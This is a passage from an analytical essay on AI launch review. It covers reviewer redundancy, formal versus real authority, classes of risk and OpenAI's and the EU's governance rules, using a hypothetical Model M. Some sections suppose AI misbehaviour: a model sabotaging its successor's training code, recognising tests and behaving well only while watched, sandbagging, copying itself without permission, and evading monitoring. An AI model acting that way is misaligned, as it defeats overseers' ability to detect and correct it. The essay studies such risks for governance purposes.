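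In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as technical components that do not affect each other's performance. He added that the same issue arises whenever someone must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

In the example, one diligent reviewer catches 70% of dangers. Three reviewers who can each block will together catch less than that if each one's detection rate falls below about 33%, less than half of what each could achieve, because the chance that all three miss a danger is then at least 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 30%. If each one's rate fell only to 50%, the three together would still catch 87.5%. A mild drop in effort therefore wastes part of the benefit of extra reviewers without cancelling it, provided that their errors are independent.

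On particular questions, though, the chance of detection can fall much more than it does on average. Each body reviewing Model M left the ten-hour result to another, so their chance of catching that problem was close to zero. A fourth body that also expected another to check it would not have changed that.

Formal models support Sagan's concern that redundancy can backfire, but they don't show that it must. *Redundancy and Reliability* shows that free riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable, because everyone else does a little less when a new member joins. But if doing a little less makes monitoring much easier for each person, the loss of effort stays small and the system can remain as reliable as before. Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error made the system backfire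 and social shirking made that effect worse, but overcompensation did not cause it to backfire. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how much real guards shirk, let alone real safety reviewers.

Reviewers can also have good reasons to relax their standards. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* treats each person's error rates as fixed, but acknowledges that an organisation's structure will generally affect when people approve. A reviewer who sees a faint warning sign and knows that a single objection will stop the launch may sensibly wait for stronger evidence than they would need if two others had to agree. *Dynamic screening* (2022) describes a related effect called "self-induced slack". When a later screening stage is added, the bar in earlier stages is lower, and the final selection can be worse. This happens when screening selects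 a small elite, and the effect reverses when screening removes only the worst cases. Predeployment review usually looks for a few dangerous models among many acceptable ones, so an extra stage seems less likely to worsen the outcome in this way.

### What yes-or-no votes leave out

Sah and Stiglitz's model assumes that committee members all want the same thing, are equally able, and tell each other only "approve" or "reject". Sah and Stiglitz justify the last assumption on the grounds that people can't share everything they know, and they call their analysis a prototype for a richer one. For Model M, limiting communication to votes leaves out most of what matters. A vote can't include the tester's doubt about the password file or a request for the rerun that would have resolved it. If the three reviewers had met for fifteen minutes, they might have agreed to rerun the test, and their individual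 error rates would then have been irrelevant.

Modeling review as a vote on a finished project also leaves out the option of changing the project. Reviewers can often do better than approve or refuse, for example by releasing the model to a few customers first or removing the feature that worries them. A reviewer whose objection can lead to a fix may object more often than one who can only stop the launch, and the objection does the company less harm. The 27.1% of false blocks would be much less troubling if most of them meant two days of extra testing.

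The numbers are the hardest part to supply. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on how companies combine individual judgements, notes that a 2012 study tested Sah and Stiglitz's predictions on mutual fund data. Funds make many investment decisions, and everyone can later see how the shares performed. An AI company makes a few major launches a year, and when it blocks one, it may never learn whether the model was dangerous, so it can't calculate its reviewers' 0.7 and 0.1 from past launches. It could plant known faults in test reports and count how many its reviewers find, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

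All of these models also assume that the rule determines the outcome. Under advisory review, an executive decides instead, and the people who write what the executive reads may want the launch more than a fully informed executive would.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior has formal authority, and a subordinate looks for projects and recommends one. At first neither knows what any project is worth, and each chooses how much effort to spend finding out. The subordinate may prefer a different project from the superior because it might help the subordinate's career or be less work.

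The superior learns enough to judge for herself with probability E. She then picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she has to rely on the subordinate, who has found out the facts with probability e and recommends his own favourite. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected benefit is

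EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The second term represents rubber-stamping. An uninformed superior could reject the subordinate's recommendation, but she accepts it because an alternative chosen blindly might be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority even though he has no formal authority.

An executive who must approve twenty launches in a quarter but has time to study only two leaves the decision on the other eighteen to whoever prepared the papers. The people who wrote the launch executive's out-of-date summary of Model M, and those who didn't update it, had more effect on the outcome than the executive did.

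Urgency makes this worse. In one version of the model, the superior can start investigating only after the recommendation arrives, and each day of checking delays the project. The less time there is before the project loses its value, the sooner she stops checking. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then have to approve it for lack of time. They add that a subordinate might gain by submitting a project late if the superior wouldn't like it, although the lateness could make her suspicious. A company can reduce the problem by giving the executive test results as they come in, well before the launch meeting.

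Sharing the superior's job among several people may help or hurt. If a safety committee has five members and each gets a fifth of the benefit from a better decision, each has less reason to read the technical report. For many assumptions about how effort rises with thoroughness, the committee as a whole then knows less than one person doing the job alone would have. But where a little checking takes little effort and thorough checking takes an extreme amount, five members who each do a little can find out more than one person. A smaller stake is enough to reduce each member's checking, even if the members don't rely on one another's diligence as Sagan's guards do.

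Closer control also reduces the subordinate's effort, because he gains less from looking for good projects when his superior overrules him more often. When their interests are far apart, he may also withhold information that would help her investigate, for fear that she will use it to overrule him. An evaluation team might do the same if it expects any doubtful result to cause a month's delay. But Aghion and Tirole limit the effect on effort to work where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Where both sides already know what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, more checking makes people behave better. Predeployment review involves both kinds of work. Closer checking should improve compliance with a written test procedure, but it may discourage a tester from trying for ten hours when the procedure asks for one.

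A footnote in the paper suggests a partial remedy. Suppose one of the possible projects would be a disaster, and the subordinate can produce evidence about it that the superior can verify at a glance. She can then refuse to sign anything until he has shown that his proposal isn't the disastrous one. She still doesn't know whether it is the best project available, but she has kept control over the most important question. A launch executive could similarly require proof that the score is below five, with the test logs attached, before reading anything else. This works only if someone has thought to list the danger and the evidence is easy to check. With a three-hundred-page safety case, the executive would again have to rely on the people who wrote it.

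The model makes rubber-stamping look more sensible than it is, because it assumes that a recommended project benefits the superior on average, even when accepted unread. If a launch could cause harm far greater than its profit, an executive who doesn't understand the evidence should refuse or postpone it. Executives who approve such launches unread may be responding to pressures outside the model. For example, they may have announced a date to customers, or the company may have to pay for a delay while people outside it would suffer most of the harm from a launch.

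Aghion and Tirole suggest that outsiders could judge where real authority lies by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warn that the count needs correcting for proposals that subordinates drop because they expect to be overruled. A launch executive who has never refused a launch may approve whatever teams submit, or may be so strict that teams don't submit doubtful models.

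## Matching the form of review to the kind of risk

In the committee models, an AI model is either safe or dangerous to release, and every reviewer is trying to find out which. Those assumptions fit the question of whether Model M can break into five networks, because a ten-hour rerun without the password file would nearly settle it. But if a recruitment agency wanted to use Model M to sort job applications, reviewers could agree on every number in the test report and still disagree about whether the tool is fair. Adding a fourth reviewer or changing the voting rule would not resolve that disagreement. Researchers who study other hazards, from dams to contaminated meat, have developed ways to choose who should review a risk and what to ask of them.

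### Classes of risk

A common way to rate a risk is to multiply its probability by the damage it would do. In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, Klinke and Renn (2006) accept this method for risks that scientists understand well and whose damage is limited and reversible. For other risks, they use a scheme from a German advisory council on global environmental change, which adds criteria such as how long the damage takes to appear, how far it spreads, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, and whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. The council sorted risks with extreme values on these criteria into six classes named after figures in Greek mythology.

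| Class | What makes the risk difficult | Example | Who should discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Very large damage, very low probability | Nuclear power, dams | Experts |
| Cyclops | Large and fairly predictable damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes; nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Experts |
| Pythia | Uncertain damage and uncertain probability | Some genetic engineering in farming | Experts, stakeholders and public interest groups |
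| Pandora | Widespread, lasting and irreversible damage that is hard to trace to a cause | Some human interventions in the environment | Experts, stakeholders and public interest groups |
| Cassandra | High damage and high probability, but a long delay | Climate change, loss of species | The people affected, including ordinary citizens |
| Medusa | Little danger according to most experts, but great public fear | Electromagnetic fields | The people affected, including ordinary citizens |

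Experts discussing a Damocles or Cyclops risk debate the facts until they agree on how to describe it, or at least on where they differ. For Pythia and Pandora risks, somebody must also decide how to balance too much precaution against too little, and Klinke and Renn say this decision cannot be made scientifically. For the last two classes, Cassandra and Medusa, Klinke and Renn recommend procedures such as mediation and direct citizen participation because people's values conflict.

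Renn (2013) uses a simpler division, based on what makes a risk hard to judge. A risk is complex if its causes are difficult to trace, and experts should establish the facts. It is uncertain if experts can't resolve the important questions, and everyone affected should help decide how to proceed. It is ambiguous if people disagree about what the same data means or how much it matters, and this calls for the widest participation. A simple risk has none of these difficulties and needs only routine management. A risk can be complex, uncertain and ambiguous at once.

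The council chose its criteria by surveying experts and discussing the results, so the scheme is an informed proposal and not a finding about which form of review works best. It also leaves out accidents that do limited damage each time but reach many people because a product is widely used. Klinke and Renn give the example of car accidents, but a model that unfairly rejects job applicants would cause harm in the same way. Assigning a risk to the Medusa class also requires care, because a company can easily persuade itself that its critics are merely frightened.

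### Rules about methods, results and planning

A review process must specify what it asks of participants as well as who they are. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analyses a similar choice that governments face when they regulate firms. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps to follow. Performance-based rules set a result and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules require the firm to plan by identifying its own hazards, choosing countermeasures and checking whether they work. For Model M, a technology-based rule might require a specific filter, a performance-based rule a score below five, and a management-based rule a written safety case.

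Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best form of regulation depends on how easily results can be measured and how alike the firms are. If a government can easily measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it, it can set a performance standard. If firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable, it can find one good method and require them all to use it. When results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly, neither approach works well, and the case for requiring firms to plan is strong.

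American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to work out where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point where they could control it, and keep records. Firms don't need advance approval for their plans, but inspectors can read the records, take samples and find a plan inadequate. A standard predeployment test can also miss the danger, as when it lasts one hour and a dangerous ability appears only after six.

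The weakness of this approach is that a firm may lack the motive to use what it knows. A Massachusetts law requires firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals but does not require them to carry out the plans. Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of flexibility only potential, because they depend on whether the regulator can get firms to take public goals seriously and act on what they find.

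More recently, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argued in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI belongs in the management-based category because the systems vary too much in design and use, and change too quickly, for fixed design rules or a single uniform test. They make an exception for narrow uses such as AI-assisted car brakes, which can take the same test as any other brakes. Their argument is persuasive for AI as a whole but weaker for particular dangers. A general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, but reviewers can still test whether it can break into computer networks. It is probably sensible to combine performance tests for the few measurable dangers with planning requirements for the rest.

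### Questions that decide the match

Taken together, these theories suggest four questions to ask about a risk before choosing how to review it.

If someone can measure a risk before release, the company can set a threshold and test against it. Otherwise, reviewers have to judge an argument about the risk, or the company has to learn about it from limited use.

Harm that nobody can undo is more likely to be over 24 times as bad as a wrongful delay. In the earlier example, that was the point at which it became better to let any one reviewer block a launch. Whether the company can undo the release is a separate question. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model.

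The best reviewer on one subject may be nearly useless on another, because different people hold the relevant knowledge. Engineers at the company know how they trained Model M, staff at a government laboratory may know which facts about nuclear weapons are secret, and a rejected applicant knows what happened at one recruitment agency.

The form of review should also depend on whether people disagree about facts or about values. More testing can settle a factual dispute, but not the question of how much risk the public should accept for better software. A technical committee with the right to block a release would be making that choice for everyone else.

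### Weapons and cyberattacks

Klinke and Renn place nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the Cyclops class because the damage is fairly predictable but its probability depends on what people decide to do. Cyberattacks aided by Model M also fit this class. Most disagreements about whether a model would help an attacker concern facts, so specialists should do most of the reviewing. Because much of the harm is irreversible, there is a good case for giving them the right to block deployment.

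Threshold tests suit these risks, provided that the threshold corresponds to a level of real-world risk. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would need to perform before it made a real attack substantially more likely. Their example is a rise of ten percentage points in the chance that a criminal group gets malware into one of America's largest companies. If the company had chosen its ten simulated networks in this way, a reviewer could explain why five was the right threshold rather than an arbitrary one.

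Campos and colleagues also pair each threshold for danger with a minimum standard for safeguards. The two are linked by a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer undertakes not to exceed. In one of the paper's examples, the tolerance is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Under that tolerance, a model that breaks into seven networks would need stronger filters than one that breaks into five, because the total risk has to stay under the same limit. If the developer cannot build safeguards that strong, it has to suspend development until it can.

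Adversarial testing checks whether the safeguards are strong enough by having skilled people try to get a model to do what the safeguards should prevent. One success reveals a weakness, but a long series of failures is weaker evidence of strong safeguards than it seems. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, since a method with that rate would fail 300 times in a row about one time in twenty. Real attackers may also think of methods that the testers did not try. An adversarial test therefore needs people with different backgrounds and enough time, and its report should describe what they tried as well as how often they succeeded.

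Nuclear weapons risks need another form of review because a company can't easily tell whether its model's answer would bring someone closer to a working bomb if the correct answer is secret. Government scientists with security clearances can run the test in a classified setting. But hardly anyone can check their work, and the launch executive may receive a verdict without the reasons for it. The executive would still sign the approval, but much of what Aghion and Tirole call "real authority" would then pass to the testers.

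### Misaligned behaviour

A misaligned model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. During the three months of internal use, for example, Model M might insert a hidden flaw into the code that trains its successor. Neither the probability nor the possible damage is well known, so this risk is closer to the Pythia class than to Cyclops.

Testing for misalignment is difficult mainly because a model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. A good result could therefore come from a harmless model or from a harmful one that recognised the test. Reviewers need several kinds of evidence, including some that would remain valid even if the model recognised the test, and a safety case is a suitable way to assemble them.

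OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five claims that such an argument could use. The developer might claim that the model cannot carry out long tasks on its own, that it applies human values even in unfamiliar situations, or that it follows instructions reliably. It might also claim that people and other AI systems would notice and stop a harmful action, or that the model lacks the access it would need to take one. Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. A security engineer can verify that Model M has no permission to change the training code without a person's approval, although that person might approve a change without reading it properly. Nobody has a comparable way to verify that a model would apply human values in unfamiliar situations.

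For that reason, a reviewer should prefer a safety case that would still hold if the claim about values were false. The reviewer should also work outside the team that trained the model but have access to its records, because outsiders with only a chat window can't see most of the relevant evidence. The decision has to come before internal deployment, because by the time of a public launch the flaw would already be in the successor's code. The company should repeat the review whenever it gives the model more independence or wider access.

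But experts can say only how uncertain they are. How much uncertainty is acceptable is the kind of question that Klinke and Renn would put to stakeholders, which here means nearly everyone. It is better to consult the public when setting the standard that all launches must meet than just before each launch. Campos and colleagues say that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. They point to aviation, where the American regulator, rather than any airline or manufacturer, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Until a regulator does this for AI, they suggest that developers at least write down their own tolerance and consult the public about it.

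### Manipulation

Manipulation covers attempts to distort what people believe or do, such as influence operations during an election. Before release, researchers can measure whether conversations with a model change people's opinions, but they can't measure the effect on an election, which depends on how many people use the model for influence operations, which voters they reach and how opponents respond. The harm would also be hard to trace to one model and might become clear only after the model was in wide use, as with Klinke and Renn's Pandora risks.

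Staged release is the natural form of review here. The company gives the model to a limited group, watches how they use it, and decides at each stage whether to admit more people. This finds frequent problems much better than rare ones. If one account in 10,000 belongs to someone running an influence campaign, a trial with 1,000 accounts has about a 90% chance of including none of them. A trial with 50,000 accounts would almost certainly include at least one, though the company would still have to recognise it. Staged release is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model could help somebody cause a catastrophe, since that might take only one user.

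Staged release also works only if the company can still withdraw the model and is willing to. The launch executive should write down what would stop the expansion before the first stage, because each stage adds customers who depend on the product, making it harder to stop even as the evidence improves. Even a prompt withdrawal can't undo an effect the model has already had on an election, so some testing of its ability to persuade should come before the first stage.

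### Discrimination and other social harms

Coglianese and Crum describe an experimental hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men. The company had trained it on historical data in which male applicants greatly outnumbered female ones. A simple rule wouldn't reliably prevent this sort of problem. For example, if a regulator banned developers from using any data about race, a model could still learn to discriminate by race from postcodes, and the ban might also prevent developers from checking whether it did.

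Reviewers can measure some of the harm, but they have to decide what to count. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs through the recruitment agency that uses Model M, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are listed as qualified in the agency's records. A tool that selects exactly those people makes no errors according to the records, but it selects men one and a half times as often as women. To select equal numbers, it would have to reject some men who are listed as qualified or accept some women who are not. One reviewer might defend the first result because it treats equally qualified people alike, while another might object that the records reflect decades of unfair judgements about who is qualified, and a larger test would not settle their disagreement.

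An impact assessment with affected people addresses both parts of the problem. The agency and its reviewers describe the intended use, estimate who would gain and lose, and ask applicants and their representatives what they would regard as unfair and what has gone wrong before. Applicants may know things that don't appear in the data, such as that people with a disability tend to leave a certain question on the form blank. They can also say which errors would hurt them most. The agency should then say which objections it accepted and why it rejected the others.

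The company that built Model M can't do all this before launch, because it doesn't know every way customers will use the model. It can test for obvious bias and tell customers the results. Each customer should do the full assessment before using the model to make decisions about people. Many of these harms, unlike an epidemic, can be reversed, since the agency can reconsider an application. That is a reason to insist on a good complaints system, though a person who never learns why they were rejected is unlikely to complain.

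The matches look like this in summary. A single launch may need several of them.

| Risk | Main evidence | Suitable reviewer | Form of review | Point of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Whether the model helps with difficult steps; attempts to defeat its safeguards | Biologists, chemists and outside testers | Threshold test, then adversarial testing of safeguards | Before release, or during development for the most dangerous abilities |
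| Nuclear weapons | Comparison with secret information | Government scientists with clearances | Classified testing | Before release |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on simulated networks; attempts to defeat safeguards | Security specialists inside and outside the company | Threshold test, then adversarial testing of safeguards | Before large-scale internal use, and again before release |
| Misaligned behaviour | Tests, records of internal use, limits on access | Researchers independent of the training team, with access to its records | Safety case | Before internal deployment, and whenever the model gets more independence |
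| Manipulation | Persuasion experiments, then patterns of actual use | Social scientists and investigators of influence campaigns | Staged release with conditions for stopping | Before each group of users gets access |
| Discrimination | Results for different groups; accounts from the people affected | Affected people, with statisticians and lawyers | Impact assessment | Before each use that affects people's lives, and after major changes |

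### How OpenAI makes the match

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives the closest attention to abilities that create a risk meeting five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability closely enough to indicate how great the danger is.
- The harm would be severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
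- The danger is new, in that nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate once it happened, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. The criteria cover measurement and reversibility, but not who holds the knowledge or whether people's values conflict. That is understandable in a document about catastrophes, but it means some other process has to review discrimination risks.

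Each tracked area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by enabling people with basic scientific training to create known biological threats. OpenAI requires security controls while it develops such a model and safeguards before it deploys one. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Such a model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Under the 2025 document, OpenAI will also halt further development at this level until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. When it published the document, OpenAI said it had no models at the Critical level.

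The timing differs because the risks begin at different stages. A model that helps strangers make known weapons is dangerous mainly once strangers can use it, whereas one that can attack almost any system may be dangerous as soon as it exists, because someone could steal it or it could act on its own. OpenAI doesn't apply this division rigidly, since a model at the High level in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

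To find out whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI starts with automated tests that have threshold scores set in advance. It may then add slower work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. It tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it uses the strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses. It treats any single result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. By that standard, the one-hour limit for Model M was a serious flaw in the test. When a score exceeds the threshold, OpenAI's internal advisers also consider how reliable the tests were before judging whether the model has reached the level.

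In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said it would also continue to use and revise its Preparedness Framework. The new framework sets a much lower bar for harm, with examples of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI defines three tiers of increasing ability for each category except manipulation. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks use much of the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

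The tiers for loss of control are the least settled, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. Misalignment is hard to test against a threshold because a model reaches the second tier partly by being able to evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. Low scores are therefore least trustworthy for the most dangerous models. OpenAI has a general rule that helps somewhat. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Applied strictly, this rule would put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a capable model is below the tier.

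OpenAI says that its approach to manipulation is at an early stage, and that measures such as monitoring after release may suit many of these risks better than testing the model beforehand. This agrees with the case for staged release but goes further, because it provides no threshold that could delay the first stage. Google DeepMind took a different view in September 2025, when it added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Such a threshold may be a poor predictor of damage to an election, but it gives reviewers a reason to examine the ability before the public gets the model.

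OpenAI puts biological testing first and plans to work with national security bodies on how to assess nuclear and radiological risks. It says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a weapon would also face large physical obstacles, such as obtaining the nuclear material. Both risks belong to the combined category, but none of its tier descriptions mentions them, so the company's reviewers have no defined nuclear result that would stop a launch.

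### Severe risks that are hard to measure

If only measurable risks can receive the strictest review, an enormous danger could receive weaker review because nobody has invented a good test for it. Developers might also have less reason to invent one, since a new test could bring new restrictions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a second list, of research categories, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria for tracking. These include a model's ability to provide nuclear and radiological assistance, act independently over long periods, survive and copy itself without permission, undermine safeguards, and sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than in real use. OpenAI commits to studying how each could cause harm, developing better tests and publishing summaries where feasible. It may later move a category to the tracked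 list.

OpenAI takes some account of risks it cannot measure, because some of these categories already affect the review of tracked risks. If testers suspect sandbagging, OpenAI may use a cautious estimate of what the model could do instead of its score. If a model has High or Critical capability in a tracked area, concern about long-range autonomy can lead OpenAI to require a separate report on safeguards against misalignment.

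But a research category has no threshold. Suppose Model M was below the High level in all three tracked areas but showed worrying signs that it could copy itself to outside computers. The planned response for that ability is to make it a tracked category, so someone would have to change the rules before they applied to the model. An executive could still delay the launch, perhaps two days before the announced date, but would have no rule to support the decision. Some risks may also be in neither group. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked areas in 2025, it didn't make it a research category, on the grounds that persuasion didn't fit the criteria. It relied on its usage policies and investigations of misuse instead.

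Measurability would be better used to decide what form a review takes than how strict it is. Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning requirements where measurement is difficult, and they don't suggest that such cases deserve less attention. For a severe risk without a good test, a company could require a safety case and place the burden of proof on the team that wants to launch. This would be less vague if the company followed Campos and colleagues in describing a harmful scenario in words and setting a limit on its probability. They also want testers to explore each model without a fixed list of dangers, since a list contains only dangers somebody has already thought of.

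Relying on evidence that is hard to score has drawbacks. A probability for an event that has never happened may be little more than a guess, and Meyer and Rowan would expect a review without measurements to become a formality. A determined team can write a plausible argument for almost any launch. Reviewers with a blocking right might also stop harmless models because nobody can prove that a harm won't occur. These are good reasons to keep developing tests and to start with limited deployments that the company can reverse, but much weaker reasons to let a model through on a severe risk because the only evidence available is hard to score.

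## What company rules say about who decides

Most of the large AI developers have published rules about who judges whether hard-to-score evidence is good enough for a launch. These rules are evidence of formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. An outsider can learn from them who may approve a launch, who may only advise, and who may change the rules, but not who wrote the summary read by the executive who decided.

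Formal rights still matter. A reviewer who has no written authority to stop a launch is unlikely to get it two days before the announced date, and an employee who wants to object can do more with a written rule to cite.

### Four responsibilities in the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a convenient framework for comparing companies. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published the final text in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

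The safety chapter requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally have it under the code | Model M's company | OpenAI's published rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body | Safety committee of the board | The board's Safety and Security Committee; for EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland |
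| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products | Head of research, launch executive | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them | An executive who does not run research or products | Safety review group, security team | The Safety Advisory Group, with the head of the safety organisation |
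| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Nobody | Outside auditors for security; otherwise not stated |

This scheme is close to the three lines model, with a board committee above the three lines. Its most useful detail is the separation in the third row, which would rule out putting the head of research in charge of the safety review group at the company that built Model M. A company may adapt the scheme to its own structure, so a different arrangement isn't automatically a breach.

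None of the four responsibilities is a right to block a decision to go ahead. Signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, but a company could assign all four responsibilities and still let one executive make that judgement against the advice of everyone below the board.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not assign assurance to anyone, but OpenAI describes it as the public summary of a fuller document, which may do so.

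### A launch under OpenAI's rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the fullest account of who decides. In 2026, OpenAI still called it "the foundation" of its approach.

The rules apply to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only employees use them. They also apply to major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, makes the final decision. The group has final authority on few other matters.

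Staff then run the automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report for the advisory group. The report must include any observation that should affect how the group interprets the results, so the password file would belong in it. The group can conclude that Model M has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for slower and deeper testing, such as a ten-hour rerun.

OpenAI has a fast track that lets the advisory group deal urgently with a report when the company's understanding of a model's safety changes. OpenAI reserves it for rare cases in which a severe risk develops quickly. To use it for Model M's late result, someone would have had to recognise the doubtful score as such a case.

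If the model has crossed a threshold, the advisory group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the residual risk and any limits to the information. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a summary published with the 2025 version, the group reviews both reports and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. It can also ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose a narrower release.

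OpenAI asks the group to keep any further demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is reasonable if it means fixing one filter instead of postponing everything. But the request guards only against demanding too much, since the framework contains no similar request to be generous with extra tests when a result is doubtful.

"Leadership" means one person, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk, so the advisory group's review is not binding. OpenAI also specifies that leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group should not be able to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, and may reappoint members after their one-year terms.

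The filibuster rule is reasonable, because without it a committee could block a launch merely by failing to finish, a power nobody had decided to give it. A deadline of, say, ten working days for the committee's opinion would also have solved this problem, without letting an executive skip the opinion.

OpenAI promises to document the reports that its advisory group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. No matching rule requires leadership to reply to the group when it rejects a recommendation. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which gives the public some explanation, but it doesn't have to mention that the advisers disagreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want a written answer to each objection before the launch, and adding this requirement looks like the easiest way to improve the document.

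Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. Under a separate policy on raising concerns, they can also report suspected breaches of the framework or concerns about how the company applies it. The tester at Model M's company could have asked for the summaries and learned that the recommendation rested on a score of two.

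### What the board gets to see

The board of directors can reverse a deployment decision or order a different course of action. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership. This makes leadership accountable to the board in Bovens's full sense.

Under an earlier version of the framework, the board would receive the advisory group's reports without having to ask for them. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the chief executive would make day-to-day decisions, while the board would be informed of the findings and could overrule him. The commentary *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes the earlier text as saying that the group would send all reports to leadership and the board "concurrently". In the 2025 version, the recommendations go to leadership, and the committee gets "visibility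 into processes" and the right to ask for more.

The newer text doesn't require the advisory group to send its reports straight to the committee, though it doesn't forbid it. The change matters most in a case like Model M's, where directors might notice a line about a faulty test if they received every report. If they have to ask for reports, they must first suspect a reason to ask, and they must ask the person whose decision they are checking.

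The 2025 framework also does not require the board to review a launch decision before the model is launched. If the board overrules the decision a month after launch, OpenAI can take the model off its servers but cannot undo any misuse that has already happened.

### Exceptions and amendments

OpenAI may make an exception and lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, on the theory that its caution then does less good. It must first rigorously confirm the situation and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

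Those conditions are serious, but the framework does not specify who decides whether they are met. Leadership makes all final decisions, so it presumably makes this one too, after hearing from the advisory group. Executives would feel the most pressure to find the conditions met when a competitor launches, so requiring the board's consent here would have been a good safeguard.

Changes to the framework follow the same path. The advisory group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, then leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The decision owner is therefore also the main author of the rules that govern its decisions. Such a framework restrains an executive mainly by making it visible when the executive departs from it.

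Much depends on how OpenAI amends the framework, as the treatment of the Critical level (the higher of its two danger thresholds) shows. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting it. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model called Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The post's link for the framework led to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

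So the designation seems to have come before the rewrite, which would go against an expectation but not break a promise. *Path to Astra* does have its own section on the safeguards required at that level. But the 2025 rule, which halts development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, does not name who decides whether a specification is good enough. An outsider can't tell whether the advisory group, the chief executive or the board made that decision for Astra.

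### Legal duties and the Irish board

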